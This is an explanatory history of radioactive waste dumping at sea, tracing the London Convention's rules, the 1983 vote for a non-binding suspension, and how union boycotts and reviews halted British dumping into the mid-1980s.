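# From the 1983 moratorium to the 1993 ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea

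## What was dumped at sea, by whom, and under what rules?

Sea dumping of radioactive waste is its deliberate disposal from ships, aircraft or platforms, either in containers that sink to the bottom or as liquid released into the water. The United States carried out the first operation in 1946, about 80 kilometres off California, and Russia the last reported one in 1993, in the Sea of Japan. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 *Inventory of Radioactive Material Resulting from Historical Dumping, Accidents and Losses* lists 14 countries, counting the Soviet Union and Russia separately, that used more than 80 sites in those years. From 1975 the London Dumping Convention, a global treaty on dumping waste at sea that is now called the London Convention, governed the practice. In February 1983 the parties voted to suspend radioactive dumping while scientists reviewed its safety, and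 in November 1993 they banned it.

### Units, waste classes and drums

Two units recur in the dispute. The becquerel (Bq) is a unit of activity equal to one atomic nucleus decaying per second. This is tiny, so inventories use the terabecquerel (TBq, a trillion becquerels) and the petabecquerel (PBq, a thousand terabecquerels). One petabecquerel equals about 27,000 curies, an older unit. The sievert (Sv) measures the radiation dose a person receives, weighted for the harm that different kinds of radiation do to different organs. Natural sources give most people a few thousandths of a sievert a year. The collective dose is the sum of the doses of everyone exposed, measured in person-sieverts. If a thousand people each receive a thousandth of a sievert, the collective dose is one person-sievert.

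Ranking the dumping countries by becquerels is only a rough guide to the risk each of them created, because no fixed rate converts becquerels on the seabed into sieverts in people. The dose depends on how fast a container leaks, where currents carry the contents, what fish and shellfish take up, and above all which radioactive substances are in the drum. Switzerland dumped more radioactivity in the Atlantic than any country except the United Kingdom, but nearly nine-tenths of it was tritium, a form of hydrogen that emits weak beta radiation and loses half its activity in about twelve years. British waste contained over nine-tenths of the alpha emitters dumped in the Atlantic. These are mostly plutonium and americium, some forms of which last for thousands of years and do far more damage per becquerel than tritium once inside the body.

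Engineers commonly sort radioactive waste into three classes. High-level waste is spent reactor fuel, or the residue left after a plant has dissolved the fuel to recover uranium and plutonium, and it is radioactive enough to give off a good deal of heat. Intermediate-level waste, such as used reactor parts, needs shielding but little or no cooling. Low-level waste includes contaminated paper, textiles and filters. Under the London Convention, waste above a limit set by the IAEA counted as high-level and could not be dumped at sea. Anything below the limit could be dumped with a permit, including much of what engineers would call intermediate-level waste. In the debates over dumping, "low-level waste" usually means everything below the IAEA's limit.

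The standard package was a 200-litre metal drum lined with concrete or bitumen, according to the IAEA's *Inventory of radioactive material entering the marine environment* (1991). Container and lining could account for up to 99 per cent of the weight, so tonnages are a poor guide to how much radioactive material was dumped. Some countries also sank solid concrete blocks. The IAEA recommended that packages stay intact during the descent and impact and leak as little as reasonably achievable afterwards, but they were not designed to stay sealed permanently. The IAEA called sea disposal "essentially a dispersal rather than a containment strategy". Planners expected much of the radioactivity to decay inside the drum and deep water to dilute what leaked out. A 1992 survey of the North-East Atlantic sites found raised levels of plutonium-238 in the water, which the IAEA interpreted as a sign of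 leaking packages.

The main European site in the last years of dumping was about four kilometres deep and about 550 kilometres beyond the edge of the continental shelf. Earlier practice was less careful. From 1950 to 1963 the United Kingdom dumped packages in the English Channel, in 65 to 160 metres of water. New Zealand dumped its first drums in 1954, in about 18 metres of water within a few miles of the coast, and dropped one load from an aircraft in the 1960s.

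### Who dumped, and how much

The activity values in the table come from the 2015 inventory and are for the time of dumping. Most of the years come from the 1991 inventory. The table leaves out a trace amount that France dumped in the Pacific.

| Country | Ocean | Years | Activity (TBq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Arctic | 1959–1991 | 38,011 |
| United Kingdom | Atlantic | 1949–1982 | 35,087 |
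| Switzerland | Atlantic | 1969–1982 | 4,419 |
| United States | Atlantic | 1949–1967 | 2,942 |
| Belgium | Atlantic | 1960–1982 | 2,120 |
| Soviet Union | Pacific | 1966–1991 | 874 |
| United States | Pacific | 1946–1970 | 555 |
| France | Atlantic | 1967–1969 | 353 |
| Netherlands | Atlantic | 1967–1982 | 336 |
| Japan | Pacific | 1955–1969 | 15 |
| Sweden, West Germany, Italy | Atlantic | 1967–1969 | 4 |
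| Russia | Arctic and Pacific | 1992–1993 | 2 |
| New Zealand | Pacific | 1954–1976 | 1 |
| South Korea | Pacific | 1968–1972 | not known |
| All countries | | 1946–1993 | about 84,700 |

The radioactive waste dumped at sea totalled about 85 PBq, though many accounts give a much higher figure from the early 1990s. *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* (1994), by IAEA staff members Sjoblom and Linsley, put the total at about 140 PBq from 13 countries, counting the Soviet Union and Russia as one. Nearly two-thirds of that total came from reactors, most of them from submarines, that the Soviet Union had sunk in the Kara Sea. The figure for those reactors was based on a 1993 Russian report, which implied 89 PBq. An international project then assessed the reactors one by one and arrived at 37 PBq. This revision accounts for almost all of the difference between 140 and 85 PBq, as the Atlantic figures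 hardly changed.

The 1983 discussions did not cover Soviet waste, because Moscow had concealed it. Without it, the IAEA counted 46 PBq dumped by twelve countries up to 1982. Of this, 42.3 PBq lay in the North-East Atlantic, and about 83 per cent of that was British. Delegates in 1983 therefore saw radioactive dumping as a Western European practice dominated by Britain. The United States had sunk some 90,000 containers, but its waste held only about a tenth as much radioactivity as Britain's, and a third of that came from the reactor shell of one submarine, the *Seawolf*.

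The dumped quantities are small compared with the other radioactivity in the sea. The IAEA puts the natural radioactivity of the oceans at more than 10 billion TBq, over 100,000 times the dumped total, and the fallout from weapons tests at more than 100 million TBq, nearly all of it tritium. Up to 2000, plants that reprocess spent fuel had discharged about 400,000 TBq into northern European waters, four to five times the total dumped by all countries. The IAEA estimates that decay had reduced the dumped activity to about 20,000 TBq by 2015 and will reduce it to less than 10,000 TBq by 2050. These comparisons are valid for total activity, but they don't show who might receive a dose or from which substances.

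Most of the countries in the table dumped waste only occasionally. West Germany, Italy and Sweden each took part in one operation, and France in two. Japan stopped in 1969 and the United States in 1970. The remaining countries dumped more, and the yearly activity going into the North-East Atlantic roughly tripled from 1974 and peaked at almost 7 PBq in 1980.

By 1982, the last year of dumping there, only Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom still took part. Their records in the 1991 inventory add up to nearly 11,700 tonnes and 4.75 PBq for 1982. Belgium dumped the most by weight, 5,100 tonnes. The United Kingdom dumped about half as much, but its waste contained 80 per cent of the radioactivity (3.80 PBq). Switzerland's waste contained 0.65 PBq, Belgium's 0.25 and the Netherlands' 0.06.

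### Two lists and a permit

Governments agreed the London Convention at a conference in London in late 1972, a few months after the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm, and it entered into force on 30 August 1975. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* (1977) contains the original text with its annexes. Article IV starts from a general prohibition and then opens exceptions to it, according to what the waste is:

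- Annex I, the "black list", names matter that no party may dump. It includes mercury, cadmium, persistent plastics and high-level radioactive waste.
- Annex II, the "grey list", names matter that a party may dump only under a special permit, which the authorities grant on a specific application made in advance. Arsenic, lead and cyanides are here, and so is all radioactive waste not covered by Annex I.
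- Any other waste needs a general permit.

National authorities issue the permits, normally those of the state where the ship loads its cargo, and no international body has to approve them. The British government therefore decided on British dumping, but had to keep records, monitor the sea and report to the secretariat at the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency in London. Annex III lists what an authority must consider before granting a permit, from the toxicity and persistence of the waste to the depth and currents of the site. Under the annex, it must also consider whether practical means of disposal exist on land and whether there is "an adequate scientific basis" for assessing the consequences of dumping. These two considerations became more awkward for the dumping countries than they may have looked in 1972.

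The IAEA had two roles under these rules, with different force in each. Annex I bans dumping high-level waste as defined by the "competent international body", "at present" the IAEA. A new IAEA definition could therefore move waste from one list to the other without a vote by the parties. The IAEA issued a provisional definition in 1974 and revised it in 1978 and 1986, as knowledge of the deep ocean improved. It set separate limits on activity per kilogram for alpha emitters, for longer-lived beta and gamma emitters, and for tritium and short-lived substances combined. Waste dumped in the North-East Atlantic from 1975 on had at most a tenth of the activity per kilogram allowed by each 1986 limit.

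Annex II gave the IAEA a weaker role. It said that parties issuing special permits "should take full account" of the agency's recommendations, which covered choosing sites, assessing environmental effects, keeping records during the operation and notifying the secretariat beforehand. The word "should" made the recommendations advisory and left the decision to the national authority.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrial democracies, provided a second layer of supervision, for Western countries only. Until 1977 each country had run its sea disposal on its own authority. In July of that year the OECD's council set up a Multilateral Consultation and Surveillance Mechanism to co-ordinate dumping by its members. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) kept the records, and a research programme kept the suitability of the Atlantic site under review,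 with yearly surveys. The mechanism covered countries that the London Convention did not yet bind. Of the four states still dumping in 1982, only the United Kingdom was among the 31 that had ratified or joined the Convention by March 1977. But the mechanism was only for OECD members, so a Pacific island state that objected to dumping had no seat in it. Such a state could vote instead at the Consultative Meeting, the regular meeting of the Convention's parties, which the treaty requires at least every two years.

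### Article XV: how the lists could change

The parties could ban all radioactive dumping without a new treaty by moving the remaining radioactive waste from Annex II to Annex I. Article XV provides an unusually quick way to make that change.

A meeting of the parties can amend the main articles by a two-thirds vote, but the amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of all parties have formally accepted it, and it binds only those that accept. An amendment to the annexes also needs a two-thirds vote at a meeting, but it then binds each party as soon as that party gives notice that it accepts. After 100 days it binds all other parties too, except those that have declared within that time that they are "not able to accept the amendment at that time". A party can withdraw its objection whenever it likes, and the amendment then applies to it. The parties had used this procedure before radioactive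 waste became the issue. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* (1979) records that they used it in October 1978 to adopt rules on burning waste at sea.

Under the Convention, an amendment needs the support of two-thirds "of those present" at the meeting. Parties that stay away and states that have not joined do not count. A party that attends and abstains is still present, so on the plain text its abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If 36 parties attend, for example, an amendment needs 24 votes in favour. With 22 votes in favour, 4 against and 10 abstentions, it fails, although 85 per cent of the votes cast supported it. Many treaties avoid this by counting only parties "present and voting", but the Convention does not. It leaves further details to rules of procedure that the parties adopt themselves.

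Each party has one vote, whatever its stake. A practising state, meaning one that carries on the activity others want to limit, gets no veto or extra weight. As of early 1977, only six of the 31 parties had ever dumped radioactive waste: France, New Zealand, Sweden, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Landlocked Afghanistan and Hungary each had the same vote as the United Kingdom. If all 31 parties attended, 21 votes would carry an amendment, and 25 parties had no dumping of their own to defend. Practising states could not block a ban by themselves, but any of them could opt out after losing the vote and lawfully carry on under the old annexes.

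They also had an argument in the opening sentence of the annex procedure, which says that changes to the lists "will be based on scientific or technical considerations". No such condition applies to changes in the main articles. The condition seems reasonable given the speed of the procedure, since a party that can be bound by saying nothing might want some assurance that the lists will change only for technical reasons. Yet the Convention appoints nobody to judge whether a proposal meets the condition. Consultative Meetings may invite scientific bodies to advise them, "particularly" on the content of the annexes, but the advice does not bind them, and the parties that vote on an amendment also decide whether its basis is scientific enough.

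Article XV covers only amendments. A Consultative Meeting may also consider "any additional action that may be required", which leaves room for a resolution that asks the parties to stop dumping but changes neither annex. The treaty does not require a two-thirds majority or a scientific basis for such a resolution, and it does not make it binding.

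## How did the 1983 meeting come to vote for a suspension?

Kiribati and Nauru, two small Pacific states, wanted to prevent a planned Japanese dumping programme in the Pacific. Spain wanted to end each summer's European dumping in the Atlantic, beyond its north-west coast. When the Consultative Meeting opened in London on 14 February 1983, the three countries did not have the votes for a binding ban. By the end of the week they had won a non-binding call, which needed only a simple majority, to stop dumping while scientists reviewed its safety.

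### The Japanese plan

Japan stopped dumping in 1969, but in 1979 its government announced that it would start again. Branch (1984), in *The Waste Bin*, describes a trial of 10,000 drums containing 500 curies (about 18.5 TBq), due in the autumn of 1981. If the trial went well, Japan would then dump up to 100,000 curies (3.7 PBq) a year. Some accounts, including Finn (1983), put the trial at 5,000 to 10,000 drums. The trial alone would have slightly exceeded the 15 TBq that Japan had dumped in total before. The full programme would have put about as much radioactivity into the Pacific each year as Britain, the largest dumper, put into the Atlantic in 1982.

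The number of drums in the full programme is less certain. The Northern Marianas Commonwealth Legislature's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 2-15* (1980) referred to "several hundred thousand". David Lange, foreign affairs spokesman of New Zealand's Labour Party, said about 100,000 a year for 20 years, according to *Nuclear waste safety disputed* in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Another New Zealand report from 1981, also in Papers Past, gave a figure of one to two million drums a year. That can't be right, because Branch puts Japan's whole stock at 460,000 drums, growing by 60,000 to 70,000 a year. Lange's figure is plausible and adds up to two million drums over 20 years, so the other report probably mistook a total for an annual rate.

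The site was at 30°N 147°E, in water about 6,000 metres deep. The Christian Science Monitor's *Marinas files protest over Japanese A-dumping* put it about 600 miles north of Maug, an uninhabited island in the Northern Marianas. It is as far north as the southern islands of Japan and about 4,000 kilometres from Nauru, though writers on the dispute often place it in the South Pacific. The nearest islanders lived in the Northern Marianas and Guam, which were under American administration and had no vote of their own at the Consultative Meeting.

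History mattered more to the islanders than distance. The United States had tested nuclear weapons at Bikini and Eniwetok in the Marshall Islands. American authorities later declared Bikini safe and its people went home, but they had to leave again when doctors found high levels of radioactive substances in their bodies. France was still testing at Mururoa, where storms washed waste from earlier tests onto the reefs in 1981. Finn suggests that this history, especially the resettlement of whole communities, may explain why any nuclear proposal in the Pacific met such resistance. In 1980 Japan and the United States started a joint study of whether to store 10,000 tons of spent reactor fuel on a Pacific island such as Palmyra. Although the plan was for storage on land, Ringius (1992), in *Radwaste Disposal and the Global Ocean Dumping Convention*, found that it added to the protests against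 dumping at sea.

Japanese officials tried to persuade Pacific islanders to accept the dumping plan. NZPA's *Japan promotes N-dump plan* reported that a four-man mission set out in August 1980 to explain it in Guam and six South Pacific countries. At a meeting on Guam, officials of Japan's Science and Technology Agency promised not to dump until they had the understanding of the Pacific peoples. The agency's director told visiting governors that one could "embrace and sleep in the same bed" with the drums. The islanders were not persuaded, and a delegation from the Northern Marianas took a petition to Tokyo on behalf of seventy organisations, whose membership Ringius puts at more than 12 million and Branch at "several million". The Northern Marianas legislature urged neighbouring governments to refuse fisheries talks with Japan, and Japanese fishermen, who feared for their own catch, threatened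 to obstruct the ships.

In February 1981 Japan postponed the trial. Ringius attributes the delay to foreign protest, opposition at home and Japan's interest in good relations with the islands, whose fishing grounds it used. That November a Japanese official said the policy had not changed but that Japan would not proceed without the understanding of the countries concerned. Nobody had defined "understanding", and Japan still held that its plan complied with the London Convention, which it had joined in late 1980.

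That claim led opponents of dumping to turn their attention to the Convention itself. In March 1982 a conference of Pacific governments at Rarotonga, in the Cook Islands, asked every eligible island country to join. According to Branch, the conference sought both to change the Convention from inside and to write a separate regional treaty that would forbid dumping in the Pacific. Some governments doubted that trying to change the Convention was worthwhile. Fiji stayed out at the time because it thought the Convention too lenient, and cited Japan's reading of the rules as proof. Kiribati joined on 11 June 1982 and Nauru on 25 August. Their scientific paper supporting a ban is dated 23 September.

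### Spain changes its position

Spain had belonged to the Convention since the 1970s and had shown no wish to change it. In November 1981 its government gave a member of parliament a written answer, published as *Vertidos de residuos radiactivos frente a las costas españolas* (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, 1981). The government said it could object to dumping at the Atlantic site only if the dumping countries broke the rules, and they had not. It saw no reasonable scientific basis for expecting harm, near or remote, and therefore no need for a wider public information campaign. It cited a 1980 NEA report, which cleared the site, 750 kilometres from Cape Finisterre, for at least five more years. It added that no other party could lawfully object if Spain chose to use the site itself.

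Fifteen months later Spain proposed the suspension. No new scientific finding explains the change, but much had happened in Galicia, the fishing region nearest the site. Greenpeace, then a small environmental organisation, had pursued the dumping ships every summer since 1978. *Greenpeace and the Dumping of Wastes at Sea* (Parmentier, 1999), by its campaigner Rémi Parmentier, describes a game of cat and mouse in which crews turned fire hoses on the protesters' dinghies one year and built cages around the dumping platforms the next, and the protesters then climbed the cages. Because the dumping governments always answered that the London Convention allowed the dumping, Greenpeace applied in 1981 for observer status at the convention's meetings.

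In the summer of 1982 thousands of people welcomed the Greenpeace crew to the Galician port of Vigo, and two trawlers carrying local politicians escorted their ship to the site. Two drums hit a dinghy carrying protesters, and the operators stopped work for 24 hours. *N-waste dumping protest suspended*, a press report in Papers Past, estimated that 25,000 people demonstrated in Galicia on a single day. The European Parliament called for an end to the dumping, and later that year Felipe González's Socialist government took office in Spain, intending to stop it.

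Fish prices may have mattered as much as the demonstrations. Clifton Curtis, president of the Oceanic Society, an American environmental group, told a symposium in 1986 that fears of contamination had weakened the market for Spanish and Irish fishermen's catch. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), Curtis called the fears unsubstantiated and said they had pushed Spain into leading the campaign for the suspension. This is a notable admission from an opponent of dumping. The weaker market gave Spain an economic interest in a halt, whether or not any radioactivity ever reached the fish.

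### A ban now, a ban in 1990, or no ban

Kiribati and Nauru asked the meeting to amend the annexes to ban the dumping of all radioactive waste at sea, with immediate effect. Jackson Davis, a biologist at the University of California and a campaigner against dumping, represented Nauru and had prepared the scientific paper that the two countries submitted.

The five Nordic countries agreed with the islands in principle but proposed that the prohibition begin in 1990, to give the dumping states time to find alternatives on land. Until then, dumping would be more strictly controlled and limited to existing sites, the quantities would not rise above their present level, and no new countries would start dumping. The proposal would have given Britain and the other Atlantic dumpers seven more years, but the limits on sites and newcomers would presumably have stopped Japan at once, which was most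 of what the Pacific urgently needed.

Denmark had wanted to go further. Ringius reports that the marine pollution division of its environment agency drew up the Danish position and tried but failed to win Nordic support for the immediate ban the islands had proposed. The division did not consult Danish scientists, who thought the risk very low, and two of the officials involved later joined Greenpeace. Ringius's account draws on interviews with a Danish radioecologist and an agency official. It suggests that even in a country with ample expertise, the officials who made the policy did not base it on the scientists' estimate of the risk.

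Britain had decided its position before the meeting. According to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, a minister told the House of Commons on 26 January that amendments must rest on sound scientific or technical considerations and that the islands had made no such case. The British delegation had instructions to oppose the amendments and tabled its own draft resolution, and the Philippines tabled another. Switzerland backed Britain fully. Japan argued that dumping under the existing rules did no harm and that those rules had a firm scientific basis. The Dutch told the meeting that they intended to store their waste on land but might have to dump once more in 1983 because they had no storage ready.

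The sharpest disagreement was over the burden of proof. Britain said that whoever wanted to change the Convention had to show that dumping was unsafe. Ireland, whose government was under pressure from a worried public, said that whoever wanted to dump had to show that it was safe. Britain could cite Article XV, which sets a scientific condition for amendments, and Ireland could cite Annex III, which tells authorities to consider the scientific basis before they grant a permit. Ringius reports that both Switzerland and the United States took Britain's side, so it is too strong to say, as Ringius does, that Britain failed to win support for its position.

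### The attack on the islands' paper

If amendments needed a scientific basis, the islands' case depended heavily on Davis's paper, *Evaluation of Oceanic Radioactive Dumping Programmes*. Its main claims were that radioactivity had leaked from old drums and entered the ocean food chain, that the models experts used to predict how it would move were uncertain and partly wrong, and that experts disagreed about the hazards of low doses of radiation.

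Davis had already used the second argument against Japan. The government of the Northern Marianas had hired Davis to examine the Japanese safety assessment, and in May 1981 it published the results, which listed seven major errors. The Japanese models assumed that leaked waste would spread evenly through the ocean. Davis replied that surveys of old American dump sites showed the waste staying near the drums, where fish could pick it up. The objection is reasonable, because an average over the whole ocean is a poor guide to the exposure of a fish that feeds beside a leaking drum. American government surveys had found burst containers at some sites, with more radioactivity than expected in the nearby water and sediment, but a later survey in Massachusetts Bay found no detectable increase.

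Leakage alone did not show harm, because planners had always allowed for it. Davis also had to show that enough radioactivity would travel from the drums to people. The islands' critics had some support on this point from within the region. The South Pacific Commission, an organisation of Pacific governments, asked a group of scientists to review all sources of radioactivity in the South Pacific. Branch, who clearly sympathises with the islanders, reports that the group did not consider the Japanese proposal a significant safety concern, though it added that too little was known about ocean processes to make exact predictions.

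Opponents at the meeting also had a letter from a scientist whose work the paper cited, probably Charles Hollister, a marine geologist at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts. According to Ringius, Hollister complained that Davis had misinterpreted research on deep-sea currents, and called the paper "clearly not the balanced scientific evaluation claimed by the authors". He recommended that the parties consider no amendment until they had such an evaluation. Hollister was not a disinterested critic, as he was a leading American advocate of burying high-level waste under the seabed, but an author can usually tell whether someone has misread his work.

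Papua New Guinea's delegation raised a different issue, the inequality of the parties' scientific resources. A British minister told Parliament that the fisheries ministry's laboratory had studied radioactivity in the sea for some 35 years. Kiribati and Nauru, by contrast, had relied on an American biologist and allied campaigners. One of these groups, the Californian Committee to Bridge the Gap, says in *Outlawing Ocean Dumping of Nuclear Waste* that it co-wrote the report. If a state had to produce an assessment as thorough as the dumping state's before it could object, most of the Convention's members could never object. This inequality was a reason to have somebody else check Davis's conclusions, but it was not a reason to accept them.

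Two of Davis's three claims were about what experts did not know. If accepted, they were a better argument for waiting than for a permanent ban. The meeting also moved towards a suspension.

### The bargain

In informal talks during the week, delegates found that the amendment would not get a two-thirds majority. Branch says the parties were about equally divided on a total ban. The delegates agreed to set the amendment aside, have experts review its scientific basis, and return to the question in 1985, when they would have the results.

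Both sides had something to gain from this. The islands kept their proposal under consideration and could hope the review would supply the evidence they had been told was missing. Britain avoided an amendment and expected the science to support its position. According to Hansard, the British government told Parliament in July that it had taken the initiative in obtaining the further scrutiny.

The agreement did not say whether dumping could continue during the review, so the dumping states could have carried on for two more summers while the experts worked. Spain proposed a resolution to suspend all dumping of radioactive waste at sea until the review was complete. Parties could support it without accepting Davis's paper, because Spain argued only that the health effects and long-term consequences were scientifically disputed. Having agreed to a review, the parties could not easily deny that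 these questions were unsettled.

The change from an amendment to a resolution also meant that the proposal needed only a simple majority, according to Ringius. Because a resolution would not be binding, it was easier to support, particularly for governments that had no dumping to give up. José Juste Ruiz, a Spanish delegate whom Ringius interviewed in 1991, recalled that the sponsors had little trouble persuading developing countries.

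The United States tried to keep the draft from coming to a vote and failed. The meeting then called the roll, country by country.

### The vote

The parties adopted the Spanish text as resolution LDC.14(7) by 19 votes to 6, with 5 abstentions. The table sorts the votes by whether each country appears in the inventory of past dumping that the IAEA later compiled.

| Vote | Had dumped radioactive waste | No recorded dumping |
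|---|---|---|
| For (19) | New Zealand, Sweden | Argentina, Canada, Chile, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Kiribati, Mexico, Morocco, Nauru, Nigeria, Norway, Papua New Guinea, Philippines, Portugal, Spain |
| Against (6) | Japan, Netherlands, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States | South Africa |
| Abstained (5) | France, Soviet Union, West Germany | Brazil, Greece |

The countries that voted in favour had almost no dumping to give up. New Zealand and Sweden had dumped very little, and none since 1976. The six countries that voted against had dumped about 95 per cent of the radioactivity the IAEA had recorded up to 1982. Three of them (Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland) had dumped waste the previous summer. Belgium, the fourth country still dumping, does not appear in the roll call. Japan and the United States had stopped long before but planned to resume, so a suspension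 would affect them too.

Canada was the most surprising supporter of the resolution. It was the only one of the seven largest Western economies to vote in favour, and the only supporter that belonged to the NEA's working group on burying high-level waste under the seabed. But a halt to the dumping of low-level waste required no change from Canada, which was not dumping any.

When the Soviet Union abstained in 1983, it was secretly dumping radioactive waste in the Arctic. It had declared none of this, and to the other delegates it appeared to be staying out of a quarrel among Western countries. A vote in favour would have publicly committed Moscow to stopping, and a vote against would have invited questions. This may be why it abstained, but that is a guess. The resolution did nothing to slow the Soviet dumping programme, which was the largest in the world.

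The American vote was also awkward because two months earlier Congress had passed a two-year moratorium on dumping low-level waste from the United States. President Reagan had opposed the moratorium, but its sponsors got it through by attaching it to a fuel-tax bill that he wanted. The American delegation in London was now voting against an international version of its own country's law. It said that decisions about dumping should rest on scientific and technical evidence, but many delegates doubted that this was the real reason because the United States had worked so hard to prevent a vote.

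Ringius thinks that the administration wanted to keep the sea open for the Navy, which had more than 100 old nuclear submarines to dispose of over the following decades. The Navy estimated that disposal would cost well over $100 million on land and less than $10 million at sea. Critics objected that its figures left out centuries of monitoring. Each submarine would have contained more than 50,000 curies, so 100 of them would have contained at least 185 PBq, more than twice the radioactivity that all countries together dumped between 1946 and 1993. Ringius adds, however, that American marine scientists generally opposed an unqualified ban and thought that politicians misjudged the risk, so the official explanation may have been sincere, though incomplete.

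Britain objected chiefly to the procedure. Hansard records a minister saying soon after the meeting that the resolution asked governments to act before they had authoritative scientific advice, and that this was "contrary to the provisions of article XV(2)". But Article XV(2) covers amendments to the annexes, and the resolution amended nothing. By July the government had softened its wording. Hansard records another minister saying that the resolution went against the "spirit" of the article and the agreed procedures for amending the annexes. This objection was fairer, because the sponsors had failed to get a two-thirds majority for a ban and had then used a simple majority to ask for much the same thing, for at least two years, without first meeting the scientific condition.

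The resolution won 76 per cent of the votes cast for or against, but the same support would not have passed an amendment. An amendment needs two-thirds of the parties present, including those that abstain. Thirty countries answered the roll call, so it would have needed at least 20 votes, and Spain's resolution won 19. The week's talks had also shown that some of the countries willing to vote for a temporary, non-binding halt would not vote for a permanent ban.

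## Why did the dumping stop when the resolution bound no one?

In April 1983, two months after the vote, a member of Parliament asked the British government for its policy on the two-year moratorium. A minister at the agriculture ministry, which licensed dumping, replied, "No such moratorium is in force." The minister explained that the parties had called only for a voluntary suspension and that the London Convention still provided for the dumping of low-level waste (Hansard, 1983).

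This was legally correct. Yet in September 1985 the parties adopted the International Maritime Organization's *Resolution LDC.21(9) Dumping of Radioactive Wastes at Sea*, in which they noted that the few dumping states "have halted such dumping" since the 1983 vote. They did not know that the Soviet Union was still dumping in secret. They were right about Western Europe, where no government sent another shipload to the Atlantic site after the summer of 1982.

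In the spring of 1983, few people would have predicted that the dumping would stop. Britain declared at once that the resolution did not bind it. Ringius reports that Britain planned to dump 3,500 tonnes that summer, containing more than 1,500 curies of alpha emitters and about 150,000 curies of beta and gamma emitters. That is about 5.6 PBq, nearly 50% more radioactivity than it dumped in 1982. Switzerland did not consider itself bound either, though it planned to dump only a small amount and to stop in 1984. France, which had not dumped in the Atlantic since 1969, intended to join the 1984 operation.

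### Greenpeace and the dump ships

Greenpeace had been trying to physically stop the dumping since July 1978, when its ship *Rainbow Warrior* found the *Gem*, which the UK Atomic Energy Authority chartered every year. A falling drum smashed one of the protesters' dinghies. Greenpeace showed its film of the encounter at a press conference in Britain, but Parmentier admits that few people took much notice at first.

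By 1982 the protesters were boarding the ships. In August they stormed the *Gem*, and the Atomic Energy Authority said this breached a High Court injunction, according to The Press' *N-waste ship stormed* (1982). A few weeks later an American, a German and a Spaniard climbed aboard the Dutch ship *Rijnborg* at night and chained themselves to its three cranes. According to a press report in Papers Past, the *Rijnborg* and a second Dutch vessel were dumping 7,000 tons of Belgian and Swiss waste.

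These actions kept little waste out of the sea. Dumping stopped for 24 hours after two drums hit a dinghy. Ringius says the operators eventually cancelled the rest of that operation, but Parmentier describes the 1982 dumping as the largest ever officially carried out at the site, with four ships and 10,000 tonnes. For 1983, Britain, Belgium and Switzerland chartered a ship with a hole in its hull, through which the crew could drop drums out of reach of dinghies. The press called it "Greenpeace-proof". If it had sailed, the tactics of the previous five summers would probably have failed.

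The actions had more effect on land than at sea. They brought the dumping to public attention in Spain and the Netherlands and gave Greenpeace the standing to approach people whose co-operation the dumping governments needed.

### The union boycott

After the February vote, Greenpeace contacted the National Union of Seamen. In March the union passed a resolution in favour of ending the dumping, mainly because its members worried about their safety when handling the waste. In April Greenpeace organised a meeting at which the Transport and General Workers' Union and two rail unions agreed to try to stop the operation. The waste had to travel from nuclear sites to a port before it was loaded, so the four unions could stop it at several points.

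In June the seamen announced they would not handle the waste, and they refused to crew the new ship. The transport workers' and train drivers' unions also told their members not to touch it, and transport unions in Belgium and Switzerland adopted their own boycotts. The British unions thought the government might use the armed forces instead. An official of the transport workers' union said "quite a lot of vessels" were preparing to sail from Spain in protest and hoped the union would join them. In July Spanish protesters burned more than 150 British flags in Galician towns.

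The British government did not change its formal position. According to a question in Parliament, the dumping was due to start on 11 July. A week after that date, according to Hansard, the minister responsible saw "no scientific justification" for withdrawing the licence for the year's operation and said its timing was up to the licence holder. At the end of August the British, Belgian and Swiss governments abandoned their plans.

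This sequence is good evidence that the boycott was the immediate cause. In July Britain still had a licence and a specially adapted ship, and its ministers still considered dumping safe and the resolution improper, but it had no crew. Parmentier, a Greenpeace campaigner, also attributes the cancellation to the boycott. Campaigners had an interest in taking credit for persuading the unions, but Ringius's account, which relies on press reports from the time, agrees on both points.

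Some of the better-known union action came too late to explain the August decision. In September the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, voted by 7,150,000 to 2,764,000 to condemn nuclear dumping at sea. It also demanded faster development of disposal sites on land and urged the government to comply with the February resolution. A second attempt in 1984 would therefore have met opposition from the TUC rather than from four transport unions alone.

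### The Holliday review

The government then agreed to a joint inquiry with the TUC. In April 1984 the environment secretary, Patrick Jenkin, announced an independent review of the scientific evidence on the safety and environmental implications of disposal at the Atlantic site. The chairman was Fred Holliday, a marine biologist and vice-chancellor of the University of Durham. The other members were Robert Clark, a zoologist who edited the *Marine Pollution Bulletin*; Brian Funnell, an environmental scientist on the government's advisory committee on radioactive waste; and Peter Taylor, director of the Political Ecology Research Group (Hansard, 1984). They were to report to two ministers and the TUC. The government would authorise no dumping until they reported, and Cefas, the government's marine science agency, confirms that none took place in 1984.

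Holliday's team reported that December. According to Jenkin's summary in Hansard (1984), the team found no evidence of harm to people or the natural environment. It praised British research on the subject and thought the models used to assess safety might overestimate the risk to people. It also found "some uncertainties about the long-term natural processes involved".

The team's findings mostly supported what ministers had been saying, but ministers could not resume dumping yet under its recommendations. The team advised Britain to wait until two international reviews were complete, the Convention's own and an assessment of the Atlantic site by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, both due in 1985. It also recommended that the government compare every way of storing or disposing of low- and intermediate-level waste, on land and at sea, and publish the results. The government accepted both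 recommendations and added that any future dumping would also depend on the IAEA's revision of its definition of waste too radioactive to dump.

The government may have agreed to so many conditions, despite having just received a favourable scientific report, because it found the uncertainties persuasive. It also still needed the cooperation of the unions, whose federation had jointly commissioned the review, and dumping against the review's advice would have invited another boycott. On the eve of the 1985 Consultative Meeting, the TUC's general secretary and the seamen repeated their opposition to any new dumping.

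### The options study and the decision of 1988

The comparison that Holliday's team had asked for became a study of the "best practicable environmental option" for each type of waste. According to Hansard (1985), the environment department kept the TUC informed and, at the TUC's suggestion, invited Holliday's team to comment on the plans and the draft results. Ministers had hoped to publish in the summer of 1985, but the study took about 15 months and appeared in March 1986.

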